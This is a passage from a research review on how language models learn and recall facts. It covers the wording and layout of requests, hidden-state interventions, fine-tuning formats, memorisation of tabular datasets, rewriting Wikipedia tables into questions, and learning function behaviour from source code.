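Both copies completed the training sentence almost perfectly and gave the right answer there almost the same probability, so they had learned the new capitals equally well. But the first copy never produced a capital after the list entry "- Capital of X:", while the second did for 97.7% of the facts. The first copy still scored 0.0% on the list entry after training on the new capitals for four times as long.

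The list entry differs from a form used in the first stage only by the hyphen at the start, which helps explain its 97.7%. "X's capital is" and "X capital:" share no pair of neighbouring tokens with any first-stage form, and they improved only to 16.5% and 22.7%. One rewording of the statement got worse. The second copy had learned to use certain layouts with new facts, but it could not respond to every kind of request for them.

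None of the eight requests is an ordinary question. The second copy was trained on questions in the first stage, so it could presumably answer questions about the new countries too, but Jang and colleagues did not report testing this.

### Wrong capitals, currencies and a handful of examples

The facts in the first stage don't have to resemble those in the second, or even be true. In one version, the researchers matched every country with another country's capital, written as key-value pairs. In another, they used currencies, written both as key-value pairs and as statements.

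| First stage | "- Capital of X:" | "The capital of X:" |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Right capitals, five forms | 97.7 | 99.3 |
| Wrong capitals | 63.9 | 72.4 |
| Currencies | 90.0 | 98.7 |

These versions also differed in the amount of text and the number of forms, so correctness may explain little of the gap between right and wrong capitals. But even wrong capitals gave most of the benefit, so the model must have learned the layout separately from the facts.

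*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) suggests that the choice of practice facts can still matter. It reports that models answer less accurately after practising on questions about poorly stored facts than on questions about well-known ones. Practising on poorly stored facts can teach a model to ignore the name in the question and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored the right one. The wrong capitals probably avoided this problem because each country still had its own answer, which the model could learn only by using the country's name.

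A model also needs few examples of a layout. In another experiment, the first stage used only statements, and the researchers wrote a small share of the second-stage capitals in the five forms. They tested the model on capitals that it had seen only as statements:

| Share of new capitals in five forms | "- Capital of X:" | "The capital of X:" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 12.2 | 50.8 |
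| 5% | 38.1 | 71.8 |
| 20% | 74.4 | 88.0 |

The 1% is only ten countries. By contrast, writing 5% of the capitals in several different sentences raised the two scores to only 0.3% and 6.2%, so it did little to prepare the model for a request that looked like a line of data.

### The last words before the answer

Whether the copy that had seen only statements answered correctly depended mostly on how the request ended. It completed "- Capital of X is" correctly for 94.8% of the facts, but "- Capital of X:" for none. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request changed the results very little.

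Jang and colleagues tested this with sixteen requests chosen in advance. They counted how many tokens at the end of each request matched the end of "The capital of X is". The model was right 2% of the time with one matching token, 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four. The rest of the wording also mattered. "The capital in X is" and "The chief city in X is" both have two matching tokens, but the model was right 89.1% of the time on the first and 8.5% on the second.

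These results led the researchers to focus on the model's hidden state at the last token before the answer, which they call the context state. A hidden state is the internal state that each layer of the model computes for every token.

### Swapping the state

They gave the statement-only copy the list entry and replaced only its context state in an early layer with the one the model had computed for "The capital of X is". This raised the score on the list entry from 0.0% to 96.3%. Putting the list entry's state into the statement cut the score on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Using a random state of the same size did not restore the score on the list entry, and neither did swapping the state at the country's name.

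The new state could have contained the answer, so the researchers used a state from a statement about a different country. The model still named the right capital 95.1% of the time. States from sentences about currencies and populations worked nearly as well. The state at the end of "The weather today is" produced the right capital 73.4% of the time when swapped in at layer 4, but only 1.8% at layer 6. The model therefore already had the capital available but did not produce it from the list entry.

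Most of the effect came down to a single direction, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases in the numbers of the hidden state. Jang and colleagues computed it from sentences that don't mention capitals:

u = average over countries of [h("The value of X is") − h("The value of X:")]

Here h is the context state at layer 4. They then added this direction to the state of a failing request:

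h′ = h + s · u / ‖u‖

Dividing by ‖u‖, the length of u, keeps only its direction. The number s sets the size of the change, and for the list entry it equals the length of the average difference between the statement's state and the list entry's. This change raised the score on the list entry from 0.0% to 92.1%, and on "The capital of X:" from 2.4% to 98.3%. Adding the average difference with this direction removed gave only 1.0% correct answers. A direction computed from birth-year facts worked almost as well for capitals, and one computed from capitals worked almost as well for birth years.

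In this small model, whether a request worked depended mainly on whether "is" or a colon came just before the answer. The model had seen the new capitals only after "is", and it had tied them to the internal state that "is" produces.

The copy trained on five forms had less of this problem. In its later layers, the states for the statement and the list entry stayed similar, while in the other copy they became less similar.

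### Shifting the state during training

The similarity of the states could have been a side effect of the first stage rather than the reason it worked. To test this, the researchers repeated the second stage on the statement-only copy with the same text. Whenever the model was about to predict a capital, they chose at random whether to leave its context state alone or shift it towards the state that a list entry, a key and value, or a question would have produced. After training, they stopped the shifts and tested the model on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to compute them.

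| Model | Facts | No shift | Random shift | Shift towards other forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Capitals | 2.4 | 10.0 | 94.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Capitals | 26.6 | 33.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Capitals | 48.2 | 72.2 | 99.3 |
| Pythia-410M | Birth years | 24.6 | 44.5 | 98.3 |

With the shift, the model never saw any new capital in another form, yet it did better than when 5% of the capitals were written in the five forms, which had given 71.8%. A model's state when it learns a fact therefore affects which requests can retrieve the fact later. Random shifts also helped somewhat, especially in Qwen, perhaps because they kept the model from tying each fact to one exact state.

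### From records to questions

All these experiments presented the new facts as sentences, whereas a database stores facts as records and the user asks for them in sentences. A fact learned in one form could well be available through the other if the model has seen enough other facts in both, because the two forms should then produce similar states. This is an inference, since Jang and colleagues never trained a model on new facts as records and then asked for them in sentences.

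Wu and colleagues used strings that are more like records, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They measured how similar the hidden state after "Gene Finley [X]" was to the states after ordinary prompts, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. Before the model practised on ordinary prompts, the similarity to differently worded prompts for the same relation was 0.58. One pass over the practice prompts raised it to 0.71, while the similarity to unrelated prompts stayed at 0.50. The mechanism would predict this change, but Wu and colleagues did not swap states, so they didn't show that it caused the better answers.

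After practising only on English prompts, the model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, though it gave the right answers higher probabilities in German and Spanish than in Chinese and Japanese.

When Wu and colleagues left out the marker [X] and trained the model on bare pairs of names, the practice prompts no longer helped with other facts. A CSV row without its header closely resembles a bare pair, so its contents may be harder to recall in answer to a question than those of a triple or a JSON record.

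Commercial models have already seen a huge number of facts in many layouts, so they may not need a separate first stage. Jang and colleagues found tentative evidence of this when they repeated the experiment with other models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to "- Capital of X:".

| Model | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.0 | 97.7 |
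| Pythia-1.4B | 4.0 | 99.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.8 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.3 | 99.7 |

Qwen's 60.3% suggests that its earlier training had taught it part of the link between sentences and list entries. Qwen also seems to have more than one way of making the link, since adding the average difference between the two states, after removing the "is" direction from it, still gave 94.4%, compared with 1.0% in Pythia-410M.

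A large amount of earlier training can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.2-1B was also trained on a very large collection of text and did hardly better than Pythia-1.4B. The mix of material, such as the share of tables, code and questions, may matter more, but the experiment can't show whether it does. The largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and Jang and colleagues point out that larger models and instruction tuning could change the size of the effect.

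### Questions before documents

Learning how facts are requested before learning the facts also helps much larger models with ordinary documents. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama-2 on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about 2023. They tested it on questions about 256 articles on films and used 1,720 other film articles, with questions, for practice. The percentages of exactly correct answers were:

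| Training | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Test articles | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Practice questions, then test articles | 28.6 | 49.7 |
| Practice questions with their articles, then test articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2 | 78.2 |

After training on the test articles alone, the smaller model could predict their text almost perfectly but answered only 27.6% of the questions. Training it on questions afterwards, as developers usually do, brought the score to 30.3%. Moving the practice material ahead of the test articles raised the score to 45.4%, and adding an extra round of questions at the start raised it to 48.1%.

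When Jiang and colleagues mixed the test articles back in with the questions, the score stayed at about 30%, so the later questions had not simply made the model forget the articles. The order also mattered within the practice material. The smaller model scored 38.2% when each question and its repeats came before the matching article, and 27.2% when they came after it.

The benefit carried over to other subjects. After practice on articles about subjects other than film, the smaller model answered 36.9% of the film questions, compared with 23.6% when the practice questions came last. After the same preparation, the model answered 58.1% of the questions about invented biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, compared with 29.6% when it trained on the biographies without preparation.

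Practice questions without their articles added only 1 point for the smaller model and 8 for the larger one. Most of the benefit appeared when the model was trained on the same practice facts in both an article and questions. Jang and colleagues' five-form model was also trained on each first-stage fact as both a statement and a request. The model they trained on wrong capitals was given only keys and values and still improved a lot, but a one-line statement is much closer to a one-line request than an article is to a question.

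If the same holds for databases, a model would learn to use records mostly from facts it sees both as records and in prose. Wikipedia has many such facts, because the text of its articles often repeats what their summary tables list. Jiang and colleagues did not train on records, so they didn't test this.

### Facts that later training puts out of reach

Later training can make a model stop answering questions about a fact without fully removing the fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one version, the model repeatedly saw a single statement of each fact in two fixed formats. In the other, it saw 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with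 answers and practical consequences.

After the twentieth fact, the researchers asked about the first nineteen. The model trained on repeated statements answered 1% of the questions correctly, and the one trained on varied examples answered 46% correctly.

To find out whether this depended on the wording of the earlier facts or of the later ones, they taught the model one fact and then ten others, and varied the two separately. The percentages of correct answers about the first fact were:

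| First fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

How well the model retained the first fact depended on how it learned the later ones. The wording of the first fact made no clear difference.

The researchers also tracked the log probability of each fact's statement. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. In the typical such case, 69% of the rise in log probability from learning the fact remained, so the model retained much of the fact even though it could no longer answer questions about it.

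Repeating one fixed statement may narrow the range of requests a model responds to, even for other facts. That would fit the results of Jang and colleagues, but O'Neill and colleagues did not examine hidden states. They also trained the model in an unusual way, on one fact at a time with no other text in between. A database mixed into ordinary training data would probably do much less harm.

Rearranging a model's own hidden states can also elicit facts that it otherwise fails to use. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, turned triples from a biomedical database and an academic one into short questions, such as "Which drug targets the gene or protein IGFBP3?" They trained six models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on these questions. The models memorised 97% to 99.8% of the answers but correctly answered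 only 5% to 18% of the questions that required chaining two facts.

The researchers then took the hidden state at the name in a two-step question and copied it from one layer to another in the same model. With the best choice of layers, the scores rose to between 18% and 54%. The copied state came from the model itself, so the model already had the information it needed for some of the questions it had failed. These scores are an upper limit, because the researchers needed the right answers to find the best layers.

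Dai and colleagues suggest that a newly learned fact often becomes available in layers that don't feed into the ones that handle the second step of a two-step question. Based on this idea, they trained models to make the state in a middle layer resemble the state in a later one. This improved two-step answers in all four models they tried and nearly doubled Qwen2.5's score.

In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, changing the state at the name had no effect, and only the state just before the answer mattered. The two failures therefore seem to have different causes. One model couldn't produce a single fact in an unfamiliar layout, and the other couldn't use one fact to look up the next.

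### Articles, questions and numbers in fine-tuning

The format of the training data matters in large commercial models too. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, all covering events after the model's original training data ended. After 40 passes through the articles, the model answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

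To find out why, they fine-tuned nearly 700 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested each on six tasks, about 4,000 tests in all. They used invented facts about real and fictional subjects, such as that a referee named Gotthard Dietrich showed 317 yellow cards in his career. They wrote two versions of each fact (the other version of this one said 305 cards) and picked one at random so that the model couldn't just guess the more plausible one.

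The researchers wrote the facts as questions with answers, longer conversations, role-play, Wikipedia-style articles or worked reasoning problems. Each format had about 10,000 characters per fact. The tests included direct questions, gaps to fill in articles and problems that required a fact as one step. They kept only test questions that a model could answer reliably when the facts were in its prompt.

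Training on questions with answers gave the best or nearly the best scores on every kind of test except reasoning problems. It even worked better than training on articles when the test was to fill a gap in an article. Training on articles gave some of the lowest scores, especially on direct questions. Models generally did best when the test resembled the training format, which helps explain the 11% in the first experiment.

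Practice in answering questions seems to help in itself, and not just because the model spends less of its training on words unrelated to the fact. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of that explanation by reducing the weight of all the words in an article that weren't part of an answer, and this hardly helped.

The Gemini models also learned numbers less well than other facts, especially when they trained on articles. Their wrong answers usually had the right order of magnitude. For example, a model gave the number of donors to a campaign as 912 instead of 578. Many database fields are numbers, so facts from tables could be harder to recall. But numbers are not always hard to learn, since Jang and colleagues' models learned populations and birth years almost perfectly from short statements.

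Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, although the amount of text per fact stayed about the same. The researchers trained only one model per setting on the larger sets. They warn that their results concern fine-tuning and do not directly show what models learn in their original training.

None of these formats was a record, but Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) used JSON in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*. They fine-tuned five models on the same 126 facts about events in 2024, written as four kinds of exercise, then asked one reworded question about each fact. Before this training, most models answered 5–10% of the questions correctly.

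| Exercise | Correct answers across the five models |
|---|---|
| Answer a question | 45–61% |
| Fill in a blank | 21–40% |
| Translate a sentence from French | 12–22% |
| Turn a sentence into JSON | 7–29% |

Jan and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from exercises that require it to understand a fact than from those that only convert text from one form to another. A simpler explanation is that the JSON and translation exercises put the fact in the prompt. The model could write the JSON record by copying from the sentence it was given, so it had little need to store the fact. The other two exercises required it to answer from memory.

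The low JSON scores therefore don't mean that models learn little from records. A model training on a data file has no sentence to copy from and must predict each value from its key and the rest of the record.

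## Tables and database records: reciting rows and answering questions

Large commercial models have trained on real data files, because many popular datasets are on the web as CSV files, and some models can recite long stretches of them. It is much less clear whether they can answer ordinary questions from the same rows. None of the studies in this section trained a model on tables alone and then asked it questions, so there is very little direct evidence. The available evidence comes mainly from tests of finished models, plus one experiment that turned tables into prose and questions before training.

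### Which tables models can recite

Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten datasets, most of them standard practice material in machine learning. They used four tests:

- In the header test, the model gets the first few rows of the file and has to continue it.
- In row completion, it gets consecutive rows from a random place in the file and has to produce the next row exactly.
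- In feature completion, it gets one row with a value missing from a column where nearly every value is unique, such as a name or a long decimal, and has to supply that value.
- The first-token test is row completion again, but only the first token of the next row counts.

A model is very unlikely to pass the first three tests by guessing, so a pass is strong evidence that it has memorised at least part of the file. A failure is weaker evidence that it has not, because another prompt might have worked.

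For GPT-4, the share of correct completions was:

| Dataset | Next row | Missing value |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 92% | no suitable column |
| Wine (chemical measurements) | 51% | 74% |
| Titanic (passenger list) | 89% | 94% |
| Diabetes (patient records) | 32% | 97% |
| Adult (US census records) | 0% | 0% |
| California Housing | 0% | 0.4% |
| Spaceship Titanic (released after GPT-4's training data ended) | 0% | 0.8% |

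Both models could continue the opening rows of Adult and California Housing but couldn't recite later rows. Bordt and colleagues suggest that programmers often print the first few rows of a dataset in notebooks they publish, so those rows appear in training data far more often than the rest. Dataset size probably matters too, since Iris has 150 rows and Wine 178, while Adult has 32,561.

Later tests found similar results. In a longer version of the study, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) ran the header and row tests on five open models. Even the largest, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, clearly recited random rows only from Iris. *CoRTeC* (2026), a paper on generating artificial tables, repeats the tests on Adult with Gemini 3.6 Flash. The model reproduced rows 2 to 25 word for word, but none of 25 random rows and none of 25 nearly unique values. Twenty-five attempts are too few to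 rule out that it has memorised a few per cent of the file. It filled in ordinary columns, such as occupation or marital relationship, no better than a conventional statistical program that had learned to predict each column from the others.

There is even less evidence that language models memorise less popular datasets. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) reports no sign of memorised records when three models took the header and row tests on three other datasets. The models could name some columns in the one drawn from the American Community Survey, but couldn't supply the column names for the other two.

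Multiple-choice questions can detect knowledge that is too weak for a model to recite. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, hid about a fifth of the values in a row and offered five ways to fill the gaps. On the Adult dataset, six models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters all beat random guessing, although none of those also tested on recitation could reproduce a single row. Davidson and colleagues similarly found that models recognise facts before they can produce them.

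Part of the effect, however, evidently comes from models knowing which values are common. The models also did fairly well on a scrambled version of the Titanic data, in which each column's values were drawn independently, so the rows no longer described real passengers. The recitation results in the same study also need some caution. Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 Iris rows correctly but scored 0 out of 250 on the first token of each row, and these two results are hard to reconcile.

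### Why reciting a row differs from answering a question

Most of the datasets that models can recite have no named entities to ask about. A row of the Diabetes file is nine numbers about an anonymous patient, so a question about one number would have to quote most of the others to identify the row. The Titanic list does have names, but feature completion gave the model a passenger's other details, including an ID and a ticket number, and asked for the name. An ordinary question would give the name and ask for a detail. Bordt and colleagues did not ask, for example, what Anna Sofia Nysten paid for her ticket, although her row gives the fare as 7.75.

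They came closer to a question when they asked the models to predict one column from the rest. The model received 20 complete examples and then a new case:

| Task | GPT-4 | Decision trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this passenger survive the Titanic? | 98% | 84% | 79% |
| Did this patient test positive for diabetes? | 75% | 75% | 78% |

The two conventional methods had learned from other rows of the same dataset and could only estimate the answer. GPT-4's 98% on the Titanic is too high for an estimate, so it must have memorized who survived. It could have learned this from the data file, but also from passenger lists and histories of the disaster.

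In the diabetes data, GPT-4 could fill in a missing decimal for 97% of patients and recite about a third of the rows in full, including the test result at the end. But this memorisation was of little use when the researchers asked for the test result in a prompt written in English. GPT-4 did no better than methods that had never seen those patients. The prompt gave it the role of a statistician and doctor and asked for its "best overall assessment", so it may have made a medical estimate instead of recalling the row.

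Memorised rows also seem to help only when the model can recognise them. In the longer study, Bordt and colleagues altered a few digits that did not affect the answer, renamed columns and rounded numbers. These changes cut accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points on memorised datasets but did not change it on datasets the models had not seen.

A model can have learned a good deal about a dataset without recalling its rows. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a test that leaves every example of one category, such as one of the three iris species, out of the prompt and then has the model label flowers of that species. A method that relied only on the prompt would score about zero because it would never have seen the missing label. The language model scored almost perfectly on Iris and on a breast cancer dataset. It clearly used knowledge from training,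 but it may have learned this from prose, since textbooks explain how the iris species differ.

The wording of the request matters even for column names. When Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-4 in a chat to list the columns of the FICO credit dataset, it replied that it had never seen the dataset. They then wrote a prompt that listed the columns of several other datasets in a fixed layout and ended with FICO and its first column. Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 continued with the right names.

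### What a model can use to predict a value in a row

The experiments on invented biographies suggest why rows might be hard to question. What follows is an inference from them, since Allen-Zhu and Li did not train on tables. Here is their Anya Briar Forger as a row in a CSV file, with its header:

```
name,birth_date,birth_city,university,major,employer,work_city
Anya Briar Forger,1996-10-02,Princeton,MIT,Communications,Meta Platforms,Menlo Park
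```

Call the values in the row v₁ to v₇, from the name to the city of work. When training reaches the employer, it raises the probability

p(v₆ | header, earlier rows, v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅)

A question about Anya's employer depends on a different probability:

p(v₆ | a question containing v₁ and a word such as "company")

To go from reciting a row to answering questions about it, the model must have learned what the sixth value in each row means and whose value it is, and the CSV file makes both hard to learn.

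The header explains what each column means, but the model reads most rows without it. If a row takes 40 tokens and the model reads chunks of 8,192 tokens, about 200 rows fit in a chunk. In a file of 100,000 people, only about 0.2% of the rows share a chunk with the header. In the other chunks, the model can work out from earlier rows that a company comes after the fifth comma, but it can only guess that the company is the person's employer.

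The identity problem is the same as in fixed-order biographies. The model can predict Meta Platforms from the date and city of birth and ignore the name. Because the columns never change order, this shortcut never fails in training.

An infobox, the summary panel at the side of a Wikipedia article, puts a field name beside each value:

```
name = Anya Briar Forger
birth_date = October 2, 1996
birth_place = Princeton
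education = MIT
major = Communications
employer = Meta Platforms
work_city = Menlo Park
```

JSON does the same:

```
{"name": "Anya Briar Forger", "birth_date": "1996-10-02",
 "birth_city": "Princeton", "university": "MIT",
 "major": "Communications", "employer": "Meta Platforms",
 "work_city": "Menlo Park"}
```

Both solve the first problem, because "employer" comes right before "Meta Platforms" in every record. Neither solves the second, because the date and city of birth still come first. The predictions for the employer are therefore:

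| Form | Tied to the word "employer"? | Tied to the name? |
|---|---|---|
| CSV row without its header | No | Weakly |
| JSON record | Yes | Weakly |
| Infobox | Yes | Weakly, unless the article's text helps |
| Separate triple | Yes | Strongly |

In all of these forms, the birth date should be the easiest value to recall, since only the name precedes it. An infobox also benefits from the article around it, which repeats the person's name and often states the same facts in sentences. Repeating the name with every value, as Lu and colleagues did with their company table, would probably help a data file most.

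A table with only two columns, such as country and capital, avoids the shortcut because the model can predict the capital only from the country. It should behave much like a list of triples once the model knows what the second column means. Large databases may be worse than the CSV row. They often keep people in one table and employers in another, linked by ID numbers, so the person's name and the company's may never appear in the same stretch of text.

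The Diabetes results fit this account. GPT-4 was far better at filling in a missing value from the rest of its row (97%) than at producing a row from the rows before it (32%), so it had linked the values within a row to one another. But the rows have no names, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-4 would have ignored a name. The predictions may also underestimate commercial models, if the benefit of reading varied text about other people carries over to records. None of these studies tested that.

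### Questions written from Wikipedia tables

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tests models with ordinary questions about facts in tables. People wrote 9,045 questions from 3,765 Wikipedia tables, and the answer to each question is a list of at least three items. One question is which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. In the harder questions, the writers also asked for details of each item, such as who received an award and whether a nomination succeeded.

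The score is F1 again, calculated over list items instead of words. A model that names three of the four winning films and one wrong film scores 75%. These are some of the results without any source text:

| Model | All questions | Simple lists | Lists with details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 60.7 | 67.7 | 50.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 37.9 | 46.2 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 36.5 | 44.5 | 24.9 |
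| Claude Opus 4.6, without reasoning | 34.6 | 43.0 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 16.0 | 22.0 | 7.3 |

GPT-5.4 had the best score without reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall. Reasoning raised scores by 3 to 9 points for the eight models tested both with and without it. Putting the Wikipedia page in the prompt helped far more, raising Claude Opus 4.6 from 34.6% to 84.7% and Gemma 4 31B from 16.0% to 80.5%. The models could therefore read the tables and write the lists, and their main difficulty was recalling the facts.

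The test doesn't trace what the models trained on, so neither the low scores nor the 60.7% can show how much models learn from tables. News reports and biographies also cover awards, elections and sports results, so a correct answer may have come from prose. Some models may never have seen the tables in Wikipedia articles. According to the description of *FineWiki*, a 2025 collection of Wikipedia articles for training, an older collection had removed every table.

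The low scores are equally hard to interpret. To answer a list question, a model must recall several facts, apply conditions such as a range of years and leave out plausible wrong items. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran did not include matching questions about lists that appear only in prose, so their results cannot separate the difficulty of learning from tables from the difficulty of answering with a list. Every model did better on questions without a range of years, such as those about settled history. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran attribute this to how often such facts recur in training data, which would make repetition at least as important as the format in which the facts appear.

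### Turning table cells into questions before training

If models learn facts poorly from raw tables, a developer can convert the tables first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, did this for Wikipedia. They had a language model extract single facts from about 6.7 million articles in FineWiki, a version of Wikipedia that keeps its tables, with separate instructions for tables, lists, numbers and prose. The model produced 312.7 million facts, of which 29.2% came from tables and infoboxes and only 34.9% from prose.

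For a table with three or more columns, the instructions required the model to vary which column supplied the answer. A row in a table of awards could therefore produce one question about who won in a given year and another about the year that person won. Each question had to include whatever identified the row, such as the award and the year. These questions deal with all the problems in the CSV example because they state what the value means and whose it is, and they also cover some facts in both directions. The model also wrote summaries, paraphrases and continuations of passages.

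Other rewriting systems, such as WRAP and Nemotron-CC, start from a whole passage and let the model choose what to mention, so they might mention an award but leave out the individual winners. On articles with at least 100 facts, the AFCS texts included 82.5% of the facts checked, compared with 61.2% for WRAP and 66.5% for Nemotron-CC.

The researchers then continued training two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on each kind of text. They tested them on PopQA, the questions made from Wikidata triples, and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models saw five example questions with answers but no source text. The percentages of correct answers were:

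| Further training | PopQA, 7B | PopQA, 32B | SimpleQA, 7B | SimpleQA, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 29.2 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Original Wikipedia articles | 25.2 | 32.0 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| WRAP | 25.7 | 32.5 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| Nemotron-CC | 26.4 | 33.0 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| AFCS | 29.8 | 37.2 | 5.6 | 9.1 |

The original articles, including their tables, contain every fact, while the AFCS texts stated about 85% of the facts checked. Training on AFCS still led to better answers, so the form in which facts appeared mattered more than complete coverage. The gain was largest for obscure subjects. For subjects whose Wikipedia pages get 100 to 1,000 views a month, the smaller model's score rose from 11.6% to 20.6%, while it hardly changed for the most popular subjects.

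Converting facts into sentences wasn't enough by itself to raise the score. In one variant, Wang and colleagues extracted only standard triples and generated text from those and the surrounding passages. The smaller model then scored 25.1% on PopQA, about the same as with the original articles. It scored 25.7% with one question per fact, 27.0% with several, and 29.8% with all the kinds of text. This is what we would expect from the work on knowledge augmentation.

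The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from tables. PopQA's questions cover facts such as authors and occupations, which Wikipedia usually gives in an article's opening sentences as well as in its infobox. The models had also completed most of their ordinary training before they saw any of this text. Unlike the original articles, AFCS also gave them practice with questions, although WRAP and Nemotron-CC included questions too and helped much less.

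Wang and colleagues did not train a model on the tables alone. A direct test would train one copy of a model on the raw rows of a table of invented people and another on sentences stating the same facts, then ask both the same questions. It should also include a version of the table with shuffled columns and one with the name repeated beside every value, to find out whether the fixed column order or the missing labels make the questions harder to answer.

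## Code: from source files to answers in words

A table lists values, while a program can also compute them. A model trained on source code could therefore carry three kinds of knowledge over to ordinary questions:

- A constant is a value that a programmer typed into the code, such as a boiling point assigned to a variable.
- A procedure is what a function computes, such as the steps that turn an income into a tax bill.
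- A hidden rule is a pattern that many lines imply but none states. If a function turns 7 into 12 and 20 into 25, the rule is probably "add 5".

Constants in code most resemble the facts in tables, but researchers have tested them least. The direct evidence is about procedures and hidden rules, and it comes from fine-tuning existing models.

### Learning what a function does from its source

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, a paper they revised in 2026, trained models on the source code of invented functions. ("Backprop" is short for backpropagation, the calculation that training uses to adjust a model's weights.) They then asked for the functions' outputs in word problems, although the models had never seen those functions run. One of the functions was:

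```python
def Blaankle(x):
    t0 = x + x
    t1 = 1 * abs(t0)
    return t1
```

The Blaankle function doubles a number and drops any minus sign, so the Blaankle of −7 is 14. A word problem gave only the function's name and an input. The procedure can't be inferred from the name, so the model had to get it from its weights.

The main set, Random Arithmetic, contains 1,000 such programs, built at random from arithmetic, loops and conditions. Some served as practice programs, for which the models saw both the source code and solved word problems. For the test programs, they saw only the source code. The researchers tried two training orders:

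| Order | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Practice programs with solved problems | Source code of the test programs |
| Retroactive | Source code of all programs | Solved problems for the practice programs |

The proactive order resembles the condition that worked best for Jiang and colleagues, in which practice questions and their articles came before the new articles. The retroactive order is closer to how developers usually build chatbots: they include code in the original training and add exercises afterwards.

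Trained in the proactive order, the model Qwen3-14B went from solving none of the problems about test programs to solving 37%. Either stage alone left accuracy low or close to zero, so the source code helped little unless the model had first learned from other programs how code relates to word problems.

Models did better when they wrote out their steps before answering. They may have recited the code from memory and then worked through it as they would with code in the prompt. But models also solved some problems without writing any steps, so they could carry out part of a procedure internally. They could also chain two programs learned separately. The smaller models needed written steps for this, while GPT-4o sometimes managed without them.

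In the retroactive order, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem itself and gets a reward for a correct answer, worked much better than ordinary fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, models first memorised the answers about the practice programs and only slowly got better at the test programs. Developers of commercial models commonly use reinforcement learning after the original training, so it could help a model use code it was trained on much earlier, though Cook and colleagues tested this only on small sets of programs.

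A model's original training, however, mixes code with everything else rather than running in two stages. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on all the material in a single mixture, its accuracy started lower but approached the two-stage result as they repeated each test program more often. They suggest that the early repeats do little because the model hasn't yet learned how code relates to outputs.

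More practice programs helped, and so did a larger model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama with 100 practice programs did about as well on the test programs as a 1-billion-parameter Llama with 800.

### LeetCode exercises and invented ciphers

Cook and colleagues repeated the experiment with 702 exercises from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. GPT-4o wrote the word problems, and the researchers ran each solution to get the correct answers. The full proactive training again gave the best results. But the models already did well before any training, since LeetCode solutions and explanations are all over the web. In the retroactive order, where the source code came first, training on the code added almost nothing to training on the solved problems alone. The LeetCode results are therefore weak evidence that models learn a procedure from its source code.

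The ciphers are a cleaner test because the researchers invented them. In one, called Alice, the first letter of a message shifts along the alphabet by a chosen number of places, and each later letter shifts one place more than the letter before it. The researchers trained GPT-4o first on LeetCode programs with solved problems and then on the source code of the ciphers. It could then encrypt messages, so what it had learned about running LeetCode programs carried over to a different kind of program.

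For comparison, the researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of encrypted messages instead of the code. They made some shifts much more common than others, as they are on the web, where a shift of 13 is a popular way to hide spoilers. This version did worse on shifts that were rare in its examples. The version trained on code performed more evenly across shifts, because the code gives the rule for every shift. Training on both the code and the uneven examples worked best.

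### One program or a hundred examples

Code can also replace many training examples. After the same first stage on Random Arithmetic, models learned a new program from its source code alone about as well as from up to 100 examples of it running, and sometimes better, whether the examples included written steps or only inputs and outputs. The first stage itself needs many solved problems, but it only has to be done once.

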